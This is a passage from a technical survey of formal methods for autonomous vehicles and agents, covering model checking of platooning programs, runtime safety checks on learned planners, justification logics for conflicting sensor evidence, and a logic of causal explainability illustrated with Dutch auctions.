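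AJPF took about 12 hours to check the program of a single following vehicle. One property is that a vehicle with the goal of joining never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. Another, of the form "belief and goal lead to action", is that a vehicle eventually starts the lane change if it has the goal of joining, does not believe it has changed lane, and always receives agreement after asking.

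AJPF cannot handle time limits or a whole platoon, so Kamali and colleagues used a second model checker, Uppaal, for those. They modelled a leader and three followers as timed automata. Uppaal took less than 3 seconds to verify, for example, that a vehicle receives permission to join only after the vehicle behind the gap has made room. It also verified that leaving the platoon takes between 30 and 50 seconds. The researchers describe this time as the sum of opening a gap (5 to 15 seconds) and changing lane (15 to 25 seconds), but that would give 20 to 40 seconds, and they do not explain the difference.

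A theorem combines the two kinds of result. Let $A_i$ be a vehicle's decision program, $V_i$ the rest of the vehicle and $C$ the communication between vehicles. A prime marks a simplified version, and $\parallel$ means that components run together. For two vehicles, the theorem has three premises:

$$V_1' \parallel A_1 \parallel C' \models \varphi_a$$
$$V_2' \parallel A_2 \parallel C' \models \varphi_a$$
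$$V_1 \parallel A_1' \parallel C \parallel A_2' \parallel V_2 \models \varphi_t$$

If all three hold, the complete system satisfies $\varphi_a$, the requirement on beliefs and actions, and $\varphi_t$, the requirement on timing. AJPF checks each real program in an environment without time limits, which allows everything the real environment does and more. Uppaal checks the timing with the programs reduced to their inputs and outputs. This reduction does not affect the timing, because Kamali and colleagues assume that the programs' internal reasoning takes no time.

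The theorem applies only if no part of the requirement mixes time limits with beliefs. It covers "the vehicle finishes within 5 seconds, and it believes it has started", but not "within 5 seconds, the vehicle believes it has started". The earlier requirement that an operator must know about a takeover within five seconds mixes the two, so a verifier could not split it this way even after replacing knowledge with stored belief.

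Kamali and colleagues built the Uppaal models by hand. They checked that the agent code has certain temporal properties of those models, but did not prove that the models match the code completely. They report no faults in the program. They also left out two procedures that a real platoon would need, one for coping with delayed messages and one for dissolving the platoon when delays persist, because AJPF could not verify any property once the program included them.

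The first study assumed that lane changes are safe. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) replaced that assumption with a controller that tracks space on the road. Each vehicle reserves the space it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lane, it claims space in the new lane, much like using a turn signal, and turns the claim into a reservation if the space is free. They reused the earlier results about the agent program and checked only the new parts. But they describe the program as unchanged in one place and as having minor changes in another. If the code changed at all, the old check does not strictly cover the new version.

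### When a neural network makes the decisions

AJPF needs a program with beliefs and goals it can look up. A neural network that turns camera images directly into a planned path has no entry for "lane clear", so AJPF cannot evaluate the formula $B_{car}\,clear$. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems and keeping learned components for tasks such as recognising objects. This may be closer to current practice than research on learned driving suggests. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, say that the driverless fleets operating in several cities use rule-based planners, although they cite no source. AJPF still could not check such a planner directly unless it was written in a suitable agent language.

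Some learned driving models describe their reasoning in words, but Gao and colleagues warn that this text may not control the car's motion. They trained a model on the internal decision records of rule-based planners, which reduced its average position error over three seconds by about 45% in a test with three cameras. The recorded reasoning determined the path in the training data, but that doesn't guarantee that the text the trained network produces determines the car's path.

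Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to check. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that coordinate groups of drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. A probabilistic model checker found that the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, with a collision probability of 0.3%, below the 1% limit. These results apply only to the trees, and Farooq and Iqbal rely on simulations to show that the networks behave similarly. The networks could still be dangerous in the 2.1% of cases where they choose a different action from the trees.

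Their safety margin is also less secure than they claim. For seven drones, they estimate a collision probability of 0.41% and a worst-case additional error of 1.68 percentage points. The worst-case total is therefore 2.09%, but they conclude that it stays well below 1%.

If the drone uses the tree as its controller, differences between the tree and the network no longer matter. Trees are easier to verify partly because each branch usually compares one quantity with a threshold, whereas a network's decision boundaries can run at any angle, as *VESPA* (2026) points out. Like a network, though, a tree has no explicit beliefs or goals, so a verifier can check what the tree does in each situation but cannot use the operators $B$ and $G$.

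A verifier can also leave the learned planner alone and check each decision before the car acts on it. In Lin, Illing and Althoff's *SanDRA* (2025), a language model ranks possible driving actions, and software translates each into temporal logic and computes which positions the car could reach without a collision. In one test, a car approached a junction with the instruction "drive faster". The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, which would have left no collision-free positions after 2.4 seconds. Its second choice also failed, but its third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed. When Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules to the check, the third choice failed too, and the car used a separate fail-safe plan to stop.

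In 800 urban scenarios, at least one of the top three actions passed the check 99.8% of the time on average. These tests used the recorded movements of other vehicles and left out the traffic rules. In use, the check depends on predictions of other vehicles' movements. The check also over-approximates the set of positions the car can reach, so an empty set proves that an action is unsafe, but there may be no safe path even when the set is not empty. The planner still has to find a safe path, and if it can't, the car must fall back on its fail-safe plan.

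BDI programs can supervise a controller that nobody has verified. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, added a small Gwendolen program to a robot that inspects nuclear sites. It has a single plan, which stops the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. AJPF verified

$$\Box(B\,too\_close \rightarrow \Diamond B\,stopped)$$

The original requirement was to stop *immediately*, but AJPF cannot express time limits, so the formula uses "eventually" instead. The formula also covers only what the program believes. The plan sends the stop command and then adds the belief "stopped", so the formula would still hold if the brakes failed. Benjumea and colleagues separately proved that, in a model of the software that passes commands to the wheels, a stop request replaces every speed command with zero. The evidence that the robot actually stops comes from their laboratory tests.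 They moved cones and barrels into its path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

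## Recording and checking the reasons for a decision

An agent program may store the belief "lane clear" without recording whether it came from the camera or from a radio message. Justification logic includes the source in the statement. The formula $t:\varphi$ means that $t$ is a reason for $\varphi$. If *cam* stands for a car's camera, $cam:clear$ means that the camera gives the car a reason to believe the lane is clear.

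The logician Sergei Artemov published the first such logic in 1995, with mathematical proofs as its justifications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011), Kurt Gödel had already proposed formulas of the form "$t$ is a proof of $F$" in a 1938 lecture, but the lecture was not published until 1995. Philosophers later extended the idea from proofs to evidence in general.

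### Combining a sensor reading with a traffic rule

Most justification logics have two axioms for combining reasons:

- application: $s:(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow (t:\varphi \rightarrow [s\cdot t]:\psi)$
- sum: $s:\varphi \rightarrow [s+t]:\varphi$ and $t:\varphi \rightarrow [s+t]:\varphi$

Suppose the camera gives a car reason to believe that a traffic light is red, or $cam:red$. The highway code gives it reason to accept that it must stop at a red light, or $code:(red \rightarrow stop)$. The application axiom then gives the car a reason to stop in two steps:

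1. From $code:(red \rightarrow stop)$, the car obtains $cam:red \rightarrow [code\cdot cam]:stop$.
2. From $cam:red$, it obtains $[code\cdot cam]:stop$.

The term $code\cdot cam$ records that the conclusion depends on both the rule and the reading. The sum axiom implies that $[code\cdot cam + radio]:stop$ also holds, whatever the radio message contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sum to a two-volume encyclopedia, which supports everything that either volume supports.

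In the standard semantics, $t:\varphi$ is true if two conditions hold. First, $\varphi$ must be true in every situation the agent considers possible, as with ordinary knowledge and belief operators. Second, the model's *evidence function* must list $t$ as admissible evidence for $\varphi$. Admissible evidence, roughly as in a courtroom, is relevant but may not be conclusive. The logic requires the evidence function to respect application and sum, but the verifier has to decide whether a blurred image is evidence of a red light.

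The evidence function also reduces the problem of logical omniscience. The statement $0=0$ and Fermat's Last Theorem are both true in every possible situation, so an agent knows both in the sense of $K$. But justification logic can distinguish the two statements, because a proof of the first is not a proof of the second.

Some justification logics add *factivity*, $t:\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, which means that whatever has a justification is true. This suits mathematical proofs, but a sensor can provide evidence for something false.

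### Adding time

In *Temporal Justification Logic*, Bucheli, Ghari and Studer (2017) combine Artemov's logic with LTL. They write $[t]_i\,\varphi$ for "$t$ is agent $i$'s justification for $\varphi$". Their models are interpreted systems with an evidence function for each agent. They prove these results:

- *Soundness and completeness.* The axioms prove exactly the formulas that are true in all the models.
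- *Internalization.* If a formula is provable, some term justifies it. This holds for an extended version of the logic in which every axiom has a justification. The extension is necessary because LTL has a rule that turns any theorem $\varphi$ into $\Box\varphi$, and the original terms include no matching operation.
- *Conservativity.* The extended version proves no new formulas in the original language.

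Earlier, Bucheli (2015), in *Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic*, had proved soundness for a related system and left completeness open.

In the basic 2017 logic, evidence and time do not interact. A map may justify the belief that a bridge will always be 4 metres high, but the car might still have no justification for any belief about the bridge's height a second later. Bucheli and colleagues discuss principles that would connect the two. The arrows inside the brackets are operations that turn one justification into another, and $X$ means "in the next state".

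| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $[t]_i\,\Box\varphi \rightarrow \Box[\Downarrow t]_i\,\varphi$ | evidence that something always holds stays usable later |
| $\Box[t]_i\,\varphi \rightarrow [\Uparrow t]_i\,\Box\varphi$ | if the same evidence supports $\varphi$ at every moment from now on, the agent can justify "always $\varphi$" now |
| $[t]_i\,X\varphi \rightarrow X[\Rightarrow t]_i\,\varphi$ | evidence about the next moment is still available when that moment comes |
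| $X[t]_i\,\varphi \rightarrow [\Leftarrow t]_i\,X\varphi$ | evidence the agent will have at the next moment already justifies a prediction |

The last principle would be a poor assumption for a car. It would mean that whenever the camera is about to show a green light, the car already has a reason to expect green. Bucheli and colleagues find this principle less plausible than the others because it implies a kind of premonition. They leave open whether logics with these principles are complete.

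Ghari (2018), in *Linear Temporal Justification Logics with Past Operators*, adds operators for the past, including $S$ for "since". An accident investigator could write

$$([cam]_{car}\,clear)\ S\ enter$$

to express that the camera has justified "lane clear" ever since the car entered the junction.

Bucheli and colleagues list open questions, two of which are important for vehicles. One is how to formalise message protocols in which one agent sends its evidence to another. The other is what happens if combining evidence takes time, so that a car with $cam:red$ and the traffic rule has a reason to stop only at the next step. Bucheli and colleagues do not present a model checker or an application to a physical system.

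Their logic also includes factivity, the rule that any justified statement is true, so it cannot treat two contradictory sensor readings as justifications at the same time. If the radar justified "the other car is fast" and the lidar, a laser rangefinder, justified "the other car is not fast", both statements would have to be true. A car whose sensors disagree therefore needs a different logic.

### Justification graphs

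Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, designed a logic for this situation. It has three kinds of information holder:

- A *belief atom* is the smallest unit of outside information, such as a sensor, a traffic rule or a goal. An agent accepts or rejects it as a whole.
- A *belief group* is any non-empty set of information holders. It has all the information that follows from pooling what its members have, even if the result is contradictory.
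- A *belief entity* is either a belief atom or a group that the modeller has singled out as having to be consistent.

A *justification graph* shows which entities are components of which others. Its arrows never form a cycle, and the atoms are at the ends. The formula $e:\varphi$ means that $e$ has the information $\varphi$, or equivalently that $e$ is a justification for $\varphi$. In the main axioms, $E$ and $F$ are groups, $e$ is an entity, and $Y\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ held one step earlier.

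| Property | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Closure | $E:(\varphi\rightarrow\psi) \rightarrow (E:\varphi \rightarrow E:\psi)$ |
| Distribution | $E:\varphi \rightarrow F:\varphi$, if every member of $E$ is in $F$ |
| Consistency | $e:\varphi \rightarrow \neg\, e:\neg\varphi$ |
| Inheritance | $E:\varphi \rightarrow e:\varphi$, if every member of $E$ is a component of $e$ |
| Perfect recall | $e:Y\varphi \leftrightarrow Y(e:\varphi)$ |

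Under another rule, every group has every theorem of the logic as information. The logic has no factivity axiom, so a sensor can be wrong.

The consistency axiom is the reason for distinguishing entities from groups. Suppose a group contains a radar that reports "fast", a lidar that reports "slow", and the rule that nothing is both. Everything follows from a contradiction, so by closure this group has every statement as information, including both "the lane is clear" and "the lane is blocked". The axiom prevents a modeller from making such a group an entity and basing decisions on it.

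From right to left, the perfect recall axiom means that an entity remembers what information it had. The left-to-right direction goes beyond recall and rules out hindsight, because an entity can have information about the previous step only if it already had that information then. For example, a car could not learn from a late message that another car had braked a second earlier. Damm and colleagues analyse each conflict at a single moment, so this restriction does not affect their examples, but it would matter in an accident investigation.

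#### Why they drop the sum axiom and keep closure

Damm and colleagues omit the sum axiom because they could not find a meaningful example that used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two other justification logics without sum, one of them from 2024. Omitting the axiom changes little in Damm and colleagues' logic, because every source $t$ has the trivial information $\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. If $s:\varphi$ holds, the application axiom then gives $[t\cdot s]:\varphi$. Adding a source to a reason therefore never destroys the reason, which is what the sum axiom was meant to guarantee. The distribution axiom expresses the same idea for groups.

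They keep closure under logical consequence because they want to find conflicts. Suppose a car has four pieces of information:

- The other car is fast.
- A lane change in front of a fast car needs a gap of 50 metres.
- The gap is 30 metres.
- The gap is large enough.

Any three of these are consistent, but all four together are not. An agent that did not have to draw conclusions from its information could hold all four without a detectable contradiction. A more realistic model of limited reasoning would therefore defeat Damm and colleagues' purpose.

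However, closure makes $s\cdot t$ equivalent to $t\cdot s$, and $s\cdot s$ equivalent to $s$, which reduces a justification to a set of sources. For example, the term $[code\cdot cam]$ becomes the group $\{code, cam\}$, which records where the information came from but not how the car combined it. The group may also include sources that contributed nothing.

### When radar and lidar disagree

On a two-lane highway, car A approaches an obstacle in its lane while car B comes up from behind in the lane to the left. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar indicates that B is slow. A prefers to change lanes after B has passed if B is fast, and before B passes if B is slow.

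A simplified version of this conflict has four belief atoms:

| Atom | Information |
|---|---|
| *radar* | $fast$ |
| *lidar* | $slow$ |
| *physics* | $\neg(fast \wedge slow)$ |
| *pref* | $(fast \rightarrow after) \wedge (slow \rightarrow before)$ |

All four together are inconsistent. A set of sources is *maximal consistent* if it is consistent but would become inconsistent with any further source. Here there are three such sets, because removing the radar, the lidar or the physical law restores consistency. In Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*, a longer version of the work, every world that A considers possible must obey physical laws. That leaves two sets:

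- $e_1 = \{radar, physics, pref\}$, which implies that A should change lane after B
- $e_2 = \{lidar, physics, pref\}$, which implies that A should change lane before B

A needs a strategy that achieves its goals in every world it considers possible, and neither option does. But contradictory evidence does not always cause a conflict. If A's only goals were to drive slowly and comfortably, it could stay in its lane and wait for B to pass, whichever sensor was right.

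#### Extracting the reasons

To find out why $e_1$ implies *after*, a program adds the opposite, $\neg\, e_1:after$, to the sources' information. The result is inconsistent. The program then removes formulas for as long as the rest stays inconsistent, until it reaches a *minimal unsatisfiable core*, in which every formula is necessary for the contradiction. Here the core is

$$radar:fast, \quad pref:\big((fast \rightarrow after)\wedge(slow \rightarrow before)\big), \quad \neg\, e_1:after$$

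The reasons for *after* are therefore the radar and A's preferences. The physical law belongs to $e_1$ but is not one of the reasons. The same method explains the sensors' disagreement, whose core consists of *radar*, *lidar* and *physics*.

#### Four stages of resolution

A believes it may be in conflict with B if every strategy that would achieve A's goals with B's help could fail when B pursues its own goals. Damm and colleagues propose four stages for resolving such a conflict, with more disclosure or cooperation at each stage:

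1. *Share observations.* B reports that it is fast. A trusts B's report more than its own sensors, so it discards the worlds in which B is slow and plans to change lane after B has passed.
2. *Share strategies.* Suppose B is still far away and might brake so hard that A would prefer to go first. A asks about this, and B answers that it will not slow down.
3. *Share goals.* Suppose B does not disclose its plans. A asks B to respect A's preference for a fast B, and B adopts this as a goal of its own.
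4. *Decide which goals to give up.* Suppose both cars want to go fast and avoid a collision, but A also wants to change lane immediately. They cannot achieve all of this. A numerical weighting puts avoiding a collision first, and then gives B priority because it is in the fast lane. A has to wait.

B's report adds a fifth atom, *report*, with the information *fast*, but this does not resolve the contradiction by itself. Two maximal consistent sets still obey the physical law, one with the radar and the report and the other with the lidar. A chooses between them using the designer's ranking of its sources. Trusting B is also questionable, because B benefits if A believes that B is fast. The weighting in the fourth stage comes from outside the logic too. Damm and colleagues say that it will have to reflect morality and law.

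The boundary between observations and strategies is less clear than it appears in the list. In the longer version's formal treatment, A's preference depends on whether B stays fast for the next three steps. A could not tell this from a report of B's current speed, so B has to announce its next three speeds, which is information about its strategy.

The resolution program repeats its search for a strategy whenever it receives new information, and moves to the next stage when it receives none. Damm and colleagues show that the program eventually stops if A's observations do not change during the search and new information only eliminates possible worlds, assumptions they call artificial. The program also does not account for deadlocks in which each car waits for the other to announce its plans. Damm and colleagues acknowledge that it may need an outside arbiter to reach a resolution.

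### Using a satisfiability solver

In 2019, Damm and colleagues knew of no efficient solver for logics with pooled information. They therefore reduced a restricted version of the problem to ordinary satisfiability. The reduction has these conditions:

- Every formula has the form $e_i:\varphi_i$, where $e_i$ is a belief atom.
- No $\varphi_i$ refers to anyone's information or beliefs.
- The new entity $e$ does not occur in the formulas, and its components are exactly the atoms that do.

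Under these conditions, $e$ is a legitimate entity exactly when $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ can all be true together. The engineer can remove the labels, pass the remaining formulas to a solver, and put the labels back on the answer.

To prove this, first suppose that $e$ is an entity. The consistency axiom guarantees that $e$ considers at least one course of events possible. Because $e$ inherits everything from its components, every $\varphi_i$ is true in that course of events. Conversely, if some course of events makes every $\varphi_i$ true, we can build a model in which that course of events is the actual one and the only one each source considers possible. All the $e_i:\varphi_i$ are then true, and $e$ is consistent.

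The conditions exclude several useful statements. "The radar has no information about B's speed" is a negation, and "either the radar or the lidar detected B" is a disjunction of two reports, so neither has the required form. "B believes that A is braking" is excluded because it concerns another agent's beliefs. Strictly, the query that extracts reasons is also excluded because it contains $\neg\, e:\varphi$, but the solver can test $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ together with $\neg\varphi$ instead.

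Damm and colleagues implemented the method in a Java program that calls the solver Yices. In their case study, two cars move between discrete positions on a two-lane highway and can change lane or speed. Each version of the input file represents one maximal consistent set of evidence. Damm and colleagues call the case study "a toy example" and report no running times or problem sizes, so it shows that the method can be programmed but not how well it scales. The program goes through every strategy in turn, and they did not try to make it efficient.

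Later applications appear to be few. Logicians have continued to develop justification logic, but as of 2026 no one seems to have implemented justification graphs on a physical vehicle, and temporal justification logic appears to have no established model checker.

### When a conclusion has more than one core

After B's report, two sources support *fast*, so the conclusion *after* has two minimal cores, one containing *radar* and *pref* and the other containing *report* and *pref*. A solver that returns a single core may return either, so a log built from its output could list the radar as a reason on one run and B's message on the next, even though the evidence was the same.

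A core is minimal if no member can be removed. It need not be the smallest possible core or contain the most reliable evidence. Damm and colleagues allow the program to return a set that is not minimal in their argument that it stops, and such a set may name irrelevant sources.

Computing every core solves the problem in small cases, but there can be very many. If a conclusion depends on ten facts and each has two independent sources, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, cores. An engineer often needs the answer to a narrower question:

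- *Is the conclusion possible without a particular source?* Remove the source and run the solver again. Without *pref*, A can no longer conclude *after*, but it can do without either the radar or the report.
- *Which failures would remove the conclusion?* Here A would have to lose either *pref* or both the radar and the report.
- *Do the accepted sources suffice?* Give the solver only those sources. If a car's owner accepts the camera but not radio messages, the solver can test whether the camera and the traffic rules imply that the lane is clear.

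None of these tests requires a complete list of cores, and their results do not depend on which core the solver finds first.

### Three meanings of "justified"

An investigator who asks whether a car's decision to pass was justified may be asking about the decision's support, its reliability or its actual basis. The logics treat these questions differently.

| Claim | Temporal justification logic | Justification graphs |
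|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the conclusion | can derive this | can derive this |
| The evidence is reliable | assumes this, by factivity | leave this to the designer |
| The car decided because of this evidence | cannot express this | cannot express this |

Support is a logical relation. A solver can confirm that "the lane is clear" follows from a camera reading of no obstacles and a rule that a lane without obstacles is clear, even if the camera is broken.

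#### A frozen camera that happens to be right

Suppose a car's camera freezes on an image of a clear lane. Ten seconds later the lane is still clear, so the entry "lane clear" stored by the car's program is true, and a camera with a good record supports it. But the program would contain the same entry if a van had pulled into the lane during those ten seconds.

The example has the same structure as those in Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Philosophers had proposed that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. In one of Gettier's counterexamples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself and, without realising it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion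 is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he does not know it.

Adding the factivity axiom does not help, because it only requires the conclusion to be true, and the conclusion is true in both examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that factivity alone does not guarantee knowledge.

Most people would say that, of the two cars, only the one with the working camera knows that the lane is clear. The operator $K$ does not give this result either, because what a car knows under $K$ depends on which faults the model includes. If the model omits frozen cameras, both cars know. If it includes them and a frozen image looks just like a live one, neither does. An engineer can separate the two cases by adding a counter that advances with every new image. A car that checks the counter can tell when an image is old, so the model can include frozen cameras and a car with a working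 camera can still know that the lane is clear.

Justification terms are useful when some sources are reliable and others are not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of a well-known puzzle, a driver sees a real red barn in an area full of fake barns, none of them red. The observation "it looks like a red barn" lets the driver know that the object is a barn, but "it looks like a barn" does not, because a fake would look the same. Ordinary epistemic logic expresses both conclusions with the same formula. Justification logic distinguishes them as $u:barn$ and $[a\cdot v]:barn$, where $u$ is the observation of a barn, $v$ is the observation of a red barn, and $a$ justifies the step from "red barn" to "barn". An engineer can then mark $v$ as reliable and $u$ as unreliable. Likewise, a car with a frozen camera and a working radar may have one bad reason and one good reason for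 the same conclusion. Engineers still have to judge which reason is good from evidence outside the logic, such as sensor tests.

#### Whether the car acted on the evidence

The earlier requirement that a car pass only on acceptable evidence had no formula in temporal or epistemic logic. Justification logic offers an obvious candidate:

$$\Box(pass \rightarrow cam:clear)$$

This formula is useful, but it is not equivalent to the requirement. Whenever the camera and the forbidden radio message agree that the lane is clear, the camera supports "clear" in both the car that acts on the camera and the car that acts on the message, so both cars satisfy the formula.

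If the model also includes cases where the message indicates a clear lane but the camera does not, the formula can identify the second car, which would pass in those cases without support from the camera. A verifier should therefore model disagreements between the sources. But the formula cannot distinguish the cars if the real sources always agree, or if the investigator has only the log of one journey.

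The core-extraction program has the same limitation. It uses everything the car has stored to compute which sources *could* support the decision. If separate software drives the car, the extracted reasons may not have influenced the decision.

An engineer can avoid the problem by building the reasons into the controller. The program could attach a list of sources to every conclusion and allow the car to pass only if "lane clear" has a derivation from accepted sources alone. A conventional check of the code would then need to show that no other path leads to the command to pass. If the controller is built another way, an engineer has to determine whether the camera's reading caused the car to pass.

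## Checking that people can learn why something happened

To find out whether a camera's reading caused a car to pass, an engineer has to ask what the car would have done with a different reading. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) combines such comparisons with a logic of knowledge. Its basic requirement is that whenever a chosen effect occurs, the agent knows a specific cause of it. The agent could be a driver, a passenger or an investigator, and can learn the cause from a dashboard message or work it out from other observations.

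### Causes as minimal changes

Suppose a car's camera and a radio message both report a clear lane, and the car passes. The cause depends on the car's program:

| The program passes if | Smallest change that stops the car | Cause of passing |
|---|---|---|
| the camera reports "clear" | change the camera's report | camera |
| the message reports "clear" | change the message | message |
| either reports "clear" | change both | camera or message |
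| both report "clear" | change either one | camera and message |

A log of the journey would look the same in all four cases. The comparison needs a model of the program because it uses executions that never happened.

Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, give three conditions for a cause on a particular execution:

- The cause and the effect both hold on that execution.
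- On the most similar executions without the cause, the effect does not hold either.
- No narrower property meets the first two conditions.

Execution A is at least as similar to the actual execution as execution B if every change in A is also a change in B. For example, suppose a bidder in an auction bids at steps 1 and 3, nobody else bids, and the bidder wins. The smallest change that prevents the win is to remove both bids, so the cause is "a bid at step 1 or a bid at step 3". A single bid at step 2 would also have won, but it is not part of the cause, because that execution requires removing both actual bids and adding a new one, and removing the two bids is enough to prevent the win.

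Let $A$ be the set of actions that the comparison may change, and $Act$ the set of all actions. The cause of $\psi$ at step $i$ of a trace $\pi$ is a set of action sequences:

$$Cause(\psi,\pi,i,A)=\{\sigma : \tau,i\models\psi \text{ for every trace } \tau \text{ with } \tau =_{Act\setminus A}\pi \text{ and } \tau\le_\pi\sigma\}$$

The first condition on $\tau$ leaves all actions outside $A$ unchanged. The second makes $\tau$ at least as similar to $\pi$ as $\sigma$ is. A sequence therefore belongs to the cause only if the effect still occurs under that sequence and under every smaller change on the way from $\pi$ to it.

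This definition also works when no execution without the effect is the most similar to the actual one. Suppose an input is on at every step, and the effect is that it is on infinitely often. To prevent the effect, the input must go off permanently at some step, but going off one step later is always a smaller change. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, handle such cases by requiring that for every execution outside the cause, there is one at least as similar to the actual execution in which the effect fails.

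### Internal, external and full explainability

The logic is called YLTL², with Y for "why". It adds two constructs to linear temporal logic with perfect-recall knowledge. The formula $C \overset{A}{\leadsto} \psi$ means that the set $C$ is the cause of $\psi$ over the actions in $A$, and $\exists C$ means "there is a set of traces $C$". If $Act(a)$ contains the actions of agent $a$, the first requirement is

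$$\Box\big(\psi \rightarrow \exists C\; K_a(C \overset{Act(a)}{\leadsto} \psi)\big)$$

The other two change only the set of actions:

| Requirement | Actions compared | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal causal explainability | the agent's own | what it could have done differently |
| External causal explainability | everybody else's | how the others brought the effect about |
| Full causal explainability | all | both, and how they interact |

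Full explainability implies the other two. Because $\exists C$ comes before $K_a$, the same set must be the cause in every situation the agent cannot rule out. If the order were reversed, the agent would only have to know that the effect has some cause. That would always hold, because every effect has a cause under this definition, although the cause may be the empty set.

### Three versions of a Dutch auction

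In a Dutch auction the price falls at every step and the first bidder wins. If several people make the first bid together, the model chooses the winner at random. Finkbeiner and colleagues use this example:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer | open | open | open | closed |
| Bidder 1 | | | bids | loses |
| Bidder 2 | | bids | | wins |
| Bidder 3 | | | bids | |

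Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at step 1, or by bidding at step 2 and winning the tie. The internal cause of the loss is therefore that Bidder 1 did not bid at step 1 or step 2. Whether Bidder 1 can learn this depends on the version of the auction:

- In the *blind* auction, bidders see only their own bids, whether they have won, and when the auction is open. As far as Bidder 1 can tell, the winning bid may have come at step 1. A bid at step 2 would then have been too late, and the cause would be only the missing bid at step 1. Bidder 1 does not know which cause is the right one.
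- In the *public* auction, everybody sees every bid, so Bidder 1 knows the cause.
- In the *explanatory* auction, the system announces when the first bid arrives but not who made it. That is enough for Bidder 1 to work out the internal cause.

They also checked a privacy requirement, $\Box\,\neg K_1\,b_2$, which means that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding at that moment.

| Auction | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
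|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Public | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Explanatory | holds | fails | fails | fails with 2 bidders, holds with 3 to 5 |

With only two bidders, an announcement at a step when Bidder 1 did not bid must refer to Bidder 2, but with three or more, it could refer to a different bidder.

The explanatory auction fails the external requirement even with two bidders, because the system announces only the first bid. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at step 1 and Bidder 1 at step 3. If Bidder 2 also bid at step 2, removing the first bid alone would not have let Bidder 1 win, so the cause of Bidder 1's loss is different than if Bidder 2 had bid only once. Bidder 1 cannot tell whether Bidder 2 bid twice.

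The model grows exponentially with the number of bidders, and so do the times for the explainability checks. These ranges cover all three auctions:

| Bidders | Each explainability check | Privacy check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78–1.02 s | 0.24–0.30 s |
| 3 | 1.39–1.89 s | 0.25–0.30 s |
| 4 | 3.19–4.03 s | 0.27–0.50 s |
| 5 | 7.24–10.4 s | 0.22–1.21 s |

Two of these verdicts are weaker than they appear. If Bidder 1 ties for the first bid and loses the random draw, the same actions could also have led to a win. The cause is then the empty set, and the internal requirement holds because Bidder 1 knows that the cause is empty. Finkbeiner and colleagues interpret this as knowing that one's actions were already optimal. But if the tie happened at step 2, the actions were not optimal, because a bid at step 1 would have won outright. They suggest treating the random draw as the action of an additional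 agent, so that an explanation can include its result.

The privacy formula is also weaker than its description, which is that Bidder 1 never knows *whether* Bidder 2 bids. In the explanatory auction, if a step is open and nothing has been announced so far, Bidder 1 knows that Bidder 2 has not bid, because nobody has. The formula also doesn't cover what bidders learn later. In a blind auction with two bidders, someone who bids at step 1 and loses can infer that the other bidder also bid at step 1. To cover both cases, the formula would have to rule out knowing either answer and refer to the past, like the stronger version of opacity for the drone that visits a depot.

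### Why the check is possible

The quantifier $\exists C$ ranges over sets of traces, which normally makes model checking undecidable. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a logic that can quantify over any set of traces, and no algorithm can check all its formulas. According to *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026), the problem remains undecidable even for a fragment that quantifies only over smallest and largest sets.

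YLTL² avoids this difficulty because each effect has exactly one cause at a given step of a given trace. The model checker therefore only has to check that the causes are equal on all traces the agent cannot distinguish, without searching for $C$. The causes are equal if every action sequence belongs to all of them or to none.

In one possible sequence in the blind auction, Bidder 1 bids at steps 2 and 3. If Bidder 2 bid at step 2, Bidder 1 could have won the tie with this sequence, so it is not in the cause of the loss. If Bidder 2 bid at step 1, Bidder 1 would still have lost, so the sequence is in the cause. Bidder 1 cannot distinguish the two cases, so no single $C$ fits both and the requirement fails. The test quantifies over individual sequences, and Finkbeiner and colleagues translate it into a decidable temporal logic.

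The first version of the paper claimed that this works for every formula of YLTL². A correction restricts it to formulas without "or" or "not" in the scope of $\exists C$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both hold, and a formula requires $C$ to be the cause of "$a$ or $b$" and also either the cause of $a$ or the cause of $b$. No set qualifies, because these are three different causes. But the test wrongly succeeds, because it examines one sequence at a time and different sequences can satisfy different alternatives. The effect must also be an ordinary temporal formula, so one cannot ask for the cause of somebody's ignorance. The three explainability requirements are within these limits.

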